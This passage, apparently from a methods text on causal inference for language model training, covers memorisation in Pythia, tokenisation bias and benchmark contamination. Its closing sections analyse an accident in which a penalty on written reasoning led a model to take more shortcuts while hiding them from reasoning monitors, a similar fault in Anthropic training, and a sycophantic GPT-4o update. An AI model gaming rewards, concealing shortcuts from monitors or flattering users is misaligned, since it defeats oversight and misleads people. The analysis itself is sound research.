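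The estimate can also be too high when a long book fills several training sequences. Training on the book's other chapters helps the model predict the chapter in question, and the model has no such help with a held-out book.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If one text's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.3 to 0.6, their log probabilities rise by the same amount but their probabilities do not. A researcher can check whether the two groups moved together before step g. As *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) explains, this is only a plausibility check, because the parallel-trends assumption concerns what would have happened afterwards.

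### An experiment nobody planned

A program shuffled the training data, so the model trained on the texts in random order, whereas policies in most economic applications are not assigned at random. Texts used at step g are therefore similar, on average, to texts used later, and parallel trends between those groups should hold on any scale used to measure the outcome. Texts the model has not reached yet would be a safer control group than held-out text, although few remain towards the end of training.

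If the held-out text is also a random sample from the same source, the simple comparison at checkpoint c is already unbiased. Difference-in-differences still works if the held-out text is harder or easier by a constant amount. It is usually more precise as well, because it compares each text with itself. If ρ is the correlation between a text's scores at the two checkpoints, then, assuming equal variances and the same ρ in both groups,

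variance of difference-in-differences = 2(1 − ρ) × variance of the simple difference.

Difference-in-differences is more precise than the simple difference whenever ρ, the correlation between texts' scores at the two checkpoints, is above 0.5. ρ should usually be far higher, since a text full of rare words is hard to predict at both checkpoints. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 400 across texts, and a researcher has 100 texts from the batch and 2,000 held-out texts. The simple difference has a standard error of 41, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of 30. With ρ = 0.99, the standard error of difference-in-differences is about 6.

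### Effects on other texts

Training on a batch changes the model's weights, so it also changes predictions on held-out text. Suppose that training raises the log-likelihood of the batch by 32 and that of held-out text by 2. The method subtracts the second from the first and gives 30. The true effect is 32 compared with skipping the step, but 30 compared with training on another random batch, which would also have raised the log-likelihood of these texts by 2. The method therefore measures what the model learned from these texts beyond what it would have learned about them from ordinary text, which is a sensible definition of memorisation.

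Near-copies cause more trouble. The model improves on a paraphrase in the control group as well as on the original, so the estimate is too low, as in the invented example of eight texts.

### Memorisation profiles of the Pythia models

Few models come with the necessary records. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a suite of language models designed for this kind of research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English documents, and once on a version without near-duplicates. Within each version, models of every size trained on the same data in the same order, and each model has 154 public checkpoints.

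Lesci and colleagues studied models of six sizes, trained on the version of the data without near-duplicates. They sampled 14,300 training sequences (100 from every thousand steps) and 2,000 held-out sequences, then scored them at 96 checkpoints. The checkpoints were a thousand steps apart, so the researchers treated everything a model trained on between two consecutive checkpoints as one large batch. The main analysis ends at step 95,000, when the models had gone through the data once.

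Lesci and colleagues call the resulting grid of estimates a memorisation profile, with a row for each large batch and a column for each checkpoint. For 4,560 of the estimates, the model had already trained on the batch. Testing each of these separately at the 5% level would produce about 228 significant results by chance, even if the model had memorised nothing. They therefore used simultaneous confidence intervals, which are wide enough to have a 95% chance of all containing the true values.

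The profiles had several features in common:

- The effect measured at the first checkpoint after training was larger early in the run and tended to shrink as the learning rate fell.
- Models then forgot part of what they had memorised, and the remaining effect levelled off after about 25,000 steps.
- At the end of the first pass through the data, the effect was largest for the most recent texts, and for many earlier ones it was no longer statistically significant.
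- Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer.
- The profile of the model with 410 million weights was a good guide to that of the largest model, while the two smallest models were worse guides.

The recency effect is the best-supported causal claim, because shuffling determined when each text appeared. The role of the learning rate is less certain. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the model store new text strongly but also overwrite older text. This is plausible, but the learning rate fell as the model matured, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of the model's maturity using only one schedule.

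The comparison between sizes has a similar problem, since the smallest model's peak learning rate was about eight times that of the largest. If lower learning rates reduce forgetting, they could explain part of the larger models' better memory. The shared data order may also explain part of the similarity between profiles, because an unusual batch would affect the same row in every model.

The model with 70 million weights showed no statistically significant memorisation at later checkpoints, but it may not have forgotten everything. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, for example, has a 95% interval of about −1 to 7, which includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the estimate. With only 100 sequences per large batch, a small lasting effect could easily go undetected.

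### The dispute over training order

Biderman and colleagues had concluded, by contrast, that training order has little effect on memorisation in the same suite. They treated a training sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then divided the sequences, in training order, into groups of 512 and counted the memorised ones in each group. For the largest model, the counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when events occur independently at a constant rate.

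The disagreement is partly due to the choice of outcome measure. A text can become more probable without the model getting all 32 tokens right. When Lesci and colleagues replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens predicted correctly, they mostly failed to detect the immediate effect of training in the model with 410 million weights.

A good Poisson fit is also weak evidence against a trend. If the average number of memorised sequences per group rose steadily from 4.75 to 5.25 over training, the variance of the counts would be 5.02 instead of 5, too small a difference to see on a plot. But a direct test for a trend would easily find it, because the run had about 286,000 groups and the average would differ between the first and second halves by 0.25, about 30 times the standard error.

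Kuditipudi and colleagues did test for a trend, because they wanted to recognise copies of a model by the traces left by the order of its training data. Across Pythia and another family of open models, OLMo, the correlation between a text's log-likelihood and its position in training was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. These correlations are small, but with up to a million sequences they could be clearly distinguished from zero. As a control, the researchers tested a Pythia model trained on the same data in a different order, and the correlation was close to zero.

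Experiments give similar results. Wei and colleagues chose when to insert texts into the training data of their Hubble models. They found that the models' memory of repeated passages rose as more copies appeared, peaked after the last copy and then decayed.

Exact recitation may depend less on the order of the training data because it often comes from repetition. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how each part of the training data affected Pythia's predictions of memorised sequences. For sequences with more than five copies, the rest of the data tended to undo the memorisation, and further copies restored it. For memorised sequences with fewer copies, the rest of the data had little effect on average. If copies are scattered throughout training, the position of any one matters little. Another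 reason to treat exact recitation as a fragile measure is that Eichin and colleagues failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

The evidence therefore suggests that order has a small but real effect. It changes the probability the model assigns to many texts, but has little effect on how many it can recite. Both groups nevertheless advise developers to put sensitive texts early in training. Lesci and colleagues expect the model to forget more of them, while Biderman and colleagues want developers to have time to notice a problem before the run ends.

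### Other ways to fill in the missing outcome

Every estimate of a text's effect needs a value for the model's performance without that text. The main alternatives to difference-in-differences obtain it in different ways:

| Method | Source of the missing outcome | Main assumption | What the effect describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | The batch's earlier score plus the change in held-out text | Parallel trends and no anticipation | The average for a batch in one model |
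| Retraining on random subsets | Models trained without the text | The two groups of runs differ only by chance | A single text, averaged over many runs |
| Influence functions | A calculation of the weights without the text | Training has settled at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface | A single text in one model |
| Extraction tests | Zero | The model could not recite the text without training on it | A single text in one model |
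| Estimates of training order | A calculation of the weights under another order | The new training path stays close to the original | The position of a batch in one run |

**Retraining** needs the weakest assumptions but the most computation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets of the data, then takes a text's average score in the models that trained on it and subtracts its average score in the models that did not. The difference is the text's average effect on models with that architecture, rather than its effect on one particular model.

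A researcher can measure a text's effect on one model by repeating the model's training run exactly, except for that text. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) uses this design on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, adding one example to a batch of 256 at step 200. The random seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, so only the example should differ between the runs.

Biderman and colleagues saved computation by repeating only the end of a run. They returned to a checkpoint 7% before the end and continued training on the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the 6.9-billion-weight model switched from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. This is strong evidence that the pronouns in the last part of training affected the model's bias, but the experiment did not measure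 the effect of pronouns earlier in training.

**Influence functions** avoid retraining by calculating how the weights would move if a text were missing:

weights without the text ≈ w + (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(w).

Here w stands for the final weights, N is the number of texts, ∇L(w) is the slope of the error on the text, and H describes how the average error curves around w. For example, suppose a model with one weight learns the average of 1,000 numbers by minimising the average of ½(w − x)² over the numbers x. If the average is 5 and we remove a 9, the slope of its error is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so the formula gives a new average of 5 − 4/1,000 = 4.996, which is correct to five decimal places.

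The formula works well here because the error has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically meet neither condition, which can severely bias the results. The method also does not apply to checkpoints in the middle of training, when the weights are still far from settled.

*MAGIC* (2025) avoids these conditions by differentiating through the whole training process, and it predicts the effect of removing data almost exactly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that MAGIC calculates how an output would respond to a slightly lower weight on each text, then assumes that removing texts has a proportionally larger effect. One calculation covers every possible set of removed texts but takes about as much computation as training. Each additional output requires another calculation.

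**Extraction tests** check whether a model can recite a text, on the assumption that it could not do so without training on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the removal experiment that Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated. They removed the exact copies of a set of 50-token sequences from the training data, and a new model trained on the remaining data still completed about 40% of those sequences. Some of the completed sequences had near-copies in the data or shared shorter passages with other texts, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting.

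When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the new model completed only about 1%. The missing outcome therefore depends on what counts as training on a text. Assuming it is zero works well if the treatment includes training on near-copies, but poorly if it covers only exact copies.

In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the checkpoints of one run to approximate how each update would have changed if the batches had come in another order. They tested the method by retraining a model with 636 million weights in ten random orders and comparing its actual performance with their predictions. The average error was between 41% and 80% of the error from guessing at random between the best and worst actual results. This is a weak baseline, since always guessing the midpoint would also beat it on average.

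Yang and colleagues also divided the data into eight batches and found that the model retained later batches better, both in their estimates and after retraining. The method needs a lot of computation when there are many batches, because it evaluates every batch at every checkpoint. For Pythia's 143,000 steps, that would take roughly as much computation as 143,000 training runs, although the same computation would then work for any number of batch orders.

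Some measures of influence describe only the path that training took. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each text moved Pythia's weights towards their final values. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology more later. These results do not show where training would have ended without a text, because the final weights already reflect that text.

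### Later uses of difference-in-differences

Researchers have also used difference-in-differences to look for leaked test questions. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) applied it to a series of models for successive years, using benchmarks released at different times. If copies of a benchmark had entered the training data after its release, its correct answers should have become more probable relative to those of benchmarks not yet released. The analysis found no such increase. A search of the training data also found little overlap, but the sample was too small to rule out leakage.

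*CleanScore* (2026) deliberately leaked 100 mathematics questions to a model by fine-tuning it on their published wording, and left 100 others untouched. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general performance, so a before-and-after comparison of scores would mix that damage with the effect of the leak. Subtracting the change on the untouched questions removes damage that affects both groups equally. The method also showed that the treatment had not worked as intended in one experiment, where the plan required accuracy on the leaked wording to rise by at least 5 percentage points relative to the untouched questions, but it fell by 22.

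The same arithmetic can compare training runs instead of moments in time. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) tested whether models that reuse their layers lose less grammatical accuracy than standard models when the training data include images as well as text. Switching to those data also changed the text. The effect of the new text cancels when one drop in accuracy is subtracted from the other, but only if it is the same for both architectures. If one architecture performs better with the new text, that advantage remains in the estimate and looks like a better response to images. The study repeated its runs with three seeds, which reduces random error but cannot show whether an advantage comes from the text or the images.

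## What can an arbitrary cut-off reveal?

Developers often apply a cut-off to a ranked list. A quality filter keeps web pages that score above a threshold, a vocabulary takes the first 32,000 entries from a longer list of candidates, and data collection stops on a certain date. Items far apart on such a list differ in many ways, but items just either side of the cut-off should be nearly alike except for the treatment. If the outcome jumps at the cut-off, the treatment probably caused the jump. This design, called regression discontinuity, dates from a 1960 paper by the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell. Unlike difference-in-differences, it doesn't need checkpoints from before the treatment.

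### Measuring the jump

Suppose each unit has a rank r, and only units ranked up to K receive the treatment. The effect at the cut-off is

lim(r→K⁻) E[Y | r] − lim(r→K⁺) E[Y | r].

E[Y | r] is the average outcome at rank r. In the first term, r approaches the cut-off from the treated side, and in the second, from the untreated side.

The formula relies on the **continuity assumption** that the average of each potential outcome would change smoothly as the rank passes K. Units may differ greatly across the list, as long as nothing except the treatment changes abruptly at the cut-off.

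In practice, few units lie close to K, so researchers use a wider window and adjust for the trend. Suppose that the outcome falls by 0.1 with every 1,000 ranks and that the treatment adds 2. The 5,000 units before the cut-off would score 2.5 higher on average than the 5,000 after it, because the average ranks of the two groups are 5,000 apart. To separate the trend from the jump, the researcher fits an equation such as

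Y = a + br + ψW + error,

where W is 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest. The height of the jump, ψ, then comes out at 2. A wide window supplies more data but relies on the trend having the assumed shape. A narrow one relies less on the shape but gives a noisier estimate.

### Words just inside the vocabulary

A language model does not process text letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One common method of building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Take a tiny invented text with "the" six times, "hen" four times and "then" three times:

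1. "h" and "e" are neighbours 13 times, so "he" enters the vocabulary.
2. "t" and "he" are neighbours 9 times, so "the" enters.
3. "he" and "n" are now neighbours only 4 times, all in "hen", which enters next.
4. "the" and "n" are neighbours 3 times, so "then" would follow.

If the developer stops after three additions, "hen" is a single token, but "then" is split into two, "the" and "n". Developers choose the stopping point in advance, often as a round number, so it doesn't depend on which words fall on either side.

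*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this cut-off to measure how much including a string in the vocabulary changes the probability that a model gives to its characters. Comparing all strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside would be misleading, because frequent strings enter early and models predict them better anyway. Training a second model without a given entry would take a lot of compute.

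The outcome is the log-probability of a string's characters, averaged over the places where the string occurs in held-out text. If a word has two tokens, the model's probability for it is the product of two predictions. A model that gives "the" a probability of 0.02, and "n" after it 0.1, gives "then" 0.002. A perfect model would assign a word the same probability however the tokeniser split it, so the effect would be zero. An untrained model that gives each of V tokens the same probability would assign 1/V to a one-token word and 1/V² to a two-token word. With 32,000 tokens, the two log-probabilities differ by about 10.4 nats. A difference of 1 nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

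The design requires knowing which strings would have entered the vocabulary next. Developers rarely publish this, even for open models such as Pythia, so Lesci and colleagues built a ranked list of 320,000 entries, cut it at several sizes and trained their own models. Their main model has 57 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000, and they analysed a window of 5,000 strings around the cut-off.

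At the cut-off, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside. The gap of 2.88 nats means that being in the vocabulary made a string's characters nearly 18 times as probable (the paper gives 17). With WordPiece, which favours pairs that occur together unusually often given the frequency of their parts, the gap was 2.51 nats. The gap was only about 1 nat in a model with 850 million weights, but it was similar in one with 340 million.

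The effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps, then slowly grew. The early fall was expected because the gap is large in an untrained model. The later growth means that the main model became more sensitive to the choice of vocabulary as its predictions improved. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this is because strings near that cut-off are more frequent, so the model gets more practice at predicting them even when they are split. All the models used the same random seed, so these comparisons don't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

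### Checks and limits of the tokenisation study

The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings, but settled once the window included at least 1,000 on each side. Curves more flexible than a straight line gave similar results, though they also fitted random noise. A poor choice of window or curve is therefore unlikely to have produced the gap.

Another common check, which looks for units bunched on one side of the cut-off as a sign of manipulated scores, is useless here because every rank has exactly one string. A placebo cut-off would be more informative. The textbook *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends looking for a jump at points where the treatment does not change, using data from only one side of the real cut-off. For instance, a jump at rank 31,000 as large as the one at 32,000 would cast doubt on the result.

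Interference is also possible, because adding "then" to the vocabulary changes how often "the" appears as a separate token. Lesci and colleagues excluded strings contained in longer vocabulary entries. This removes the most obvious cases, but strings can still affect one another indirectly because they share one model.

The running variable, which determines treatment, is also discrete here, whereas the limit formula assumes that units can lie arbitrarily close to the cut-off. A later volume of the textbook, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023), describes an alternative for variables with only a few distinct values: treating assignment within a small window as if it were random. The usual method is reasonable with thousands of ranks, and the estimates from the narrowest windows are unstable, which suggests that the alternative would be imprecise.

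The estimate is local to strings near rank 32,000. Lesci and colleagues think it may apply more widely because the fitted lines are almost flat. But the line on the treated side is fitted only to strings that are in the vocabulary, so its flatness doesn't show how well the model would have predicted a very common word such as "the" if the tokeniser had split it.

The treatment also combines several changes. When a string is in the vocabulary, the model can predict it in one step instead of two or more, represents it with its own list of numbers, and processes a shorter sequence. The model also trains less often on the string's parts. The estimate is the total effect of these changes and does not show which matters most.

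This limits its use for choosing a vocabulary size. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a positive effect indicates a larger vocabulary could help. But the effect of adding one entry on that entry's own characters could differ from the effect of adding thousands of entries on all text. A larger vocabulary would also need more weights and might make it harder for the model to learn what related words have in common.

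### The end of the training data as a cut-off

Developers usually state a date on which a model's training data ends. Test questions published before that date may have leaked into the data, which is called contamination, while later questions should be new to the model. If the model does better on the earlier questions, contamination may be the reason. Outsiders can make this comparison even for a closed model, since they need only dated questions and the model's answers.

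Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, 2023) used the September 2021 cut-off of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They tested the models on 8,116 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. If copied solutions had helped a model, it should have done better on problems that appeared more often, but only among those published before the cut-off.

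| Model | Odds ratio before the cut-off | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

The odds ratio measures how the odds of passing a test case change when the logarithm of the GitHub count rises by one. For GPT-4, the odds rose by 4.5% on earlier problems and did not change on later ones. This pattern is more convincing than a drop in accuracy alone, because a general rise in difficulty would not by itself remove the link between GitHub count and passing. The difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo's two ratios could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals overlap considerably.

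The intervals may also be too narrow. The analysis counts each test case as a separate trial, but a single program runs on all the test cases for a problem and often passes or fails them together. Later problems also had less time to accumulate copies, so the GitHub count may measure something different for them.

On Project Euler, a site with mathematical programming puzzles, the odds ratio for GPT-4 was 1.478 before the cut-off. Neither model solved any of the 72 later puzzles in the analysis, so the study could not estimate a later ratio. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that unknown confounders could affect both exposure and performance. Their results are fairly good evidence that GPT-4 benefited from having some Codeforces problems in its training data, but they do not show how much it benefited.

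More recent comparisons have given mixed results. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade three models' proofs for 145 competition problems. All three models scored lower on problems published after their own cut-offs. The researchers suggest the cause could be contamination or difficulty with unfamiliar problems.

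A change in the mix of competitions could have the same effect. The average score was 3.09 out of 7 on Putnam competition problems but 1.26 on US team selection test problems. If all the problems came from these two competitions and Putnam's share fell from a half to a quarter, the average would fall by 0.46 points without any contamination.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings. It tries to account for difficulty by comparing earlier and later tasks within each of three levels. An agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on earlier tasks at the easy level (64.6 against 42.1) but lower at the medium and hard levels. An agent based on GPT-5 also showed no consistent advantage on earlier tasks. With only 40 tasks and margins of error as large as 22.6 points, the study could easily have missed a substantial effect of contamination.

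In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 summaries of past research and asked for five ideas that researchers might pursue next. At least one idea matched a later paper in 74.4% of the earlier forecasts and 72.8% of the later ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). They explicitly decline to draw a causal conclusion from this comparison.

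Contamination could have added more than 8.5 percentage points, the upper end of the interval. Li and colleagues say that the interval cannot put a limit on the causal effect, because it covers only random variation. The two periods also differed in how many past papers were available, how many future papers a forecast could match, and possibly how difficult the topics were. If later forecasts had more papers to match, that could have hidden a larger benefit from contamination in the earlier ones.

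### Why dates make weaker cut-offs

With an ordinary running variable, a larger sample provides more units near the cut-off, so researchers can narrow the window. When the running variable is time, they often have to use observations far from the cut-off. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, argue that this is hard to reconcile with the usual assumptions. They add that observations close together in time may be related, that short-term and long-term effects may differ, and that tests for sorting near the cut-off often do not apply. They consider the design closer to an event study, which follows an outcome before and after an event.

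Exposure to test questions also tends to change gradually. People keep copying and discussing a question long after it is published, so recent questions have fewer copies in the training data. Suppose, for example, that leaking a question raises accuracy on it by 20 points, and that the share of questions leaked falls steadily from 80% for those published a year before the cut-off to zero at the cut-off. Suppose also that questions get harder over time, which lowers accuracy by 1 point a month.

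| Window on each side | Drop due to contamination | Drop due to difficulty | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 points | 1 point | 1.7 points |
| 12 months | 8 points | 12 points | 20 points |

The narrow window removes most of the change in difficulty, but also most of the change in exposure. The wide window gives a total of 20 points. That total happens to equal the true effect on a leaked question, but more than half of it comes from difficulty.

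Difficulty can change in ways that are hard to notice. In the Codeforces data, the median length of the test inputs shown with a problem was 18 characters before the cut-off and 38 after it. Official difficulty ratings may not reflect such changes, so adjusting for the ratings does not necessarily correct for them.

The stated date may also be a poor guide to what the model has trained on. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated cut-offs by measuring how well models predicted newspaper articles from different months. For models trained on the Pile, the estimate agreed with the records, as predictions began to worsen in early 2020, when the Pile's last collection of web pages ended.

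For many other models, the two differ. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for sudden falls in the scores.

| Model | Date stated by the developer | Falls in score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2024 and early 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
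| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first date and to 0.05 at the second. Its training data may have covered the period between them less thoroughly, so a before-and-after comparison at January 2025 would group together questions with very different exposure. But the model declined to answer nearly half the questions from that period. A low score can therefore mean that developers trained a model to be cautious about recent events, not that it lacked the information. Models' own statements about their cut-offs are even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, which was a year too early.

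*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cut-off date. The release date is a safer boundary, provided the developer doesn't later change the weights or add new information to the model's instructions. Leaving out questions from between the two dates avoids some errors, but it widens the time gap between the earlier and later questions, so their difficulty may differ more.

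### The wording of the questions

Even with the right cut-off date, the result depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78) on problems from papers published after the cut-off, whereas contamination should make it lower.

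The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of these papers. Three models now scored between 0.7 and 2.3 points lower on later papers when a language model judged the answers. Scores were also lower on most other measures, although one model did slightly better on later papers by one measure of word overlap. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline after the researchers reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

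A likely explanation is that models recognise the original wording but not the new version. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model. They used influence functions to rank 10,000 training documents by their estimated effect on each answer. The source paper was among the top three for every fill-in-the-blank question but for only 25% of the rewritten ones. The training data may therefore contain the source material even when there is no decline.

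The rise of 2.19 points remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results. Their interval treats the eight models' results in the two subjects as 16 independent observations, but the models answered the same questions. If the later questions were easier, most of the results would rise together, so the interval is probably too narrow.

A better use of dates is to compare how models whose training data end in different years answer the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. *What Improves During Pretraining?* did this with its series of models and found that scores on three benchmarks with different release dates improved in similar patterns. The comparison would be harder with commercial models, because newer ones may have been trained more on similar tasks.

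### How much contamination a test can detect

Outsiders can also check a model's predictions for signs of contamination without using dates. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models and found that only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. In one experiment, they used samples of 2,000 documents from four parts of the Pile, and the Pythia models had trained on half of these documents.

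- **Comparison with unseen text** was right in 28 of 32 cases. It tests whether a model predicts the suspect text better than similar text that it did not train on. When the two kinds of text differ for other reasons, it can give false alarms.
- **Comparison with artificial text** was right in 12 cases. It uses another model to write the comparison text, but 2,000 documents were too few to train that model well.
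- **Adding examples to the prompt** was right in 16 cases. It assumes that examples from a dataset help a model less if it has already trained on that dataset. The method flagged every sample, so it was right only about those the model had trained on.

A finding of no contamination can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to distinguish these possibilities by calculating a test's statistical power, the probability that it detects contamination of a given size. Let α be the share of questions that the model trained on and m the number of questions tested. Let e be the difference in average score between questions the model trained on and new ones, measured in standard deviations of the scores for new questions. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm,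 the test needs roughly

m = (2.49/(αe))².

Halving the share of leaked questions therefore quadruples the number that the test needs. The formula gives these values for the smallest share that a test could reliably detect:

| Questions tested | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

These figures assume an unlimited supply of new questions for comparison. With 1,000 suspect questions and only 250 new ones, the test is no more precise than in the row for 200.

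The value of e depends on how the leak happened. When Shihab and colleagues added four copies of each leaked question to a small model's training data, e was about 1.0 for exact copies and 0.7 for paraphrases. When they added only the answers, they could not distinguish the result from that of training without a leak.

The formula also overestimates power, at least for small samples. In nine combinations of model and text that passed a validity check, it was supposed to give 80% power, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. The researchers suspect that the formula's bell-curve approximation fails with so few questions. Simulating the test on questions whose status was known worked better, giving 78.5% to 92% power in eight cases. In the ninth, the procedure did not recommend a sample size.

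Low power is also a problem for comparisons based on dates. With 100 questions on each side of the cut-off and accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on six benchmarks raised its scores by 10.8 points on average. With that many questions, a comparison would detect an effect of this size less than half the time, even if every earlier question had leaked and difficulty had not changed.

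An auditor of a closed model usually has no questions that the model is known to have trained on, and so cannot estimate e. Without that estimate, or some further assumption, the auditor cannot work out what share of questions leaked or how large a leak the test would have missed. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that developers' records of their training data are still the most reliable evidence.

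## When can a training accident or a model update serve as an experiment?

A training accident or model update can serve as an experiment if its timing or target is unrelated to the outcome. If a developer changes a model because its scores are falling, the scores may keep falling even if the change did nothing. A server misconfiguration avoids this problem because falling scores do not cause it. The researcher also needs a credible comparison, such as a similar model that was not affected, to estimate what would have happened without the event. The event must also not change how the outcome is measured. For example, a hospital that starts punishing staff for reporting their mistakes will receive fewer reports, even if staff make just as many mistakes.

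### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of cheating. A model can cheat in training by taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

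The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They compare the start and end of one small run, which was not part of any released model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

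Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. They would have seen only the shortcuts that the model mentioned, so they could not have told whether it was taking fewer shortcuts or mentioning a smaller share of them. The share mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned would then have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46.

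On that assumption, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only 10%, while shortcut-related words fell by 61%. The model probably also used fewer of these words when it did mention a shortcut, so counting words would have been even more misleading than counting mentions.

Comparing the start and end of a run cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of everything else that changes during training. Google therefore examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is difference-in-differences with one run in each group. It is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, because ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to produce a gap of this size.

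The evidence that the penalty led to more shortcuts is weaker. A model may find more shortcuts simply because it has had more practice, and the constant number of mentions in the second run does not rule this out. If shortcuts had also risen by 26% in that run, from the same starting point and with no change in the number mentioned, the unmentioned share would have reached about 30% without any penalty. To measure the penalty's effect on unmentioned shortcuts, a researcher needs the unmentioned share in both runs.

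Looking for shortcuts in the model's solutions avoids relying on the text that the penalty changed. But this measure can also fail if training leads the model to take shortcuts that the researcher cannot recognise.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a similar accident, in which a fault exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. A reader's comment on the post quotes a statement that the fault affected only computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In principle, a researcher could compare the model's reasoning on these tasks with its reasoning on others. However, a habit learned on the affected tasks could spread to the others, and this interference could make the fault's effect look too small.

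The post also suggests testing for such a fault by changing the reasoning, leaving the rest of the transcript alone and seeing whether the score changes. But its author doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models write out relatively little of their reasoning. The author thinks a more likely cause is that the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning.

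### Change, observe, undo, observe

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

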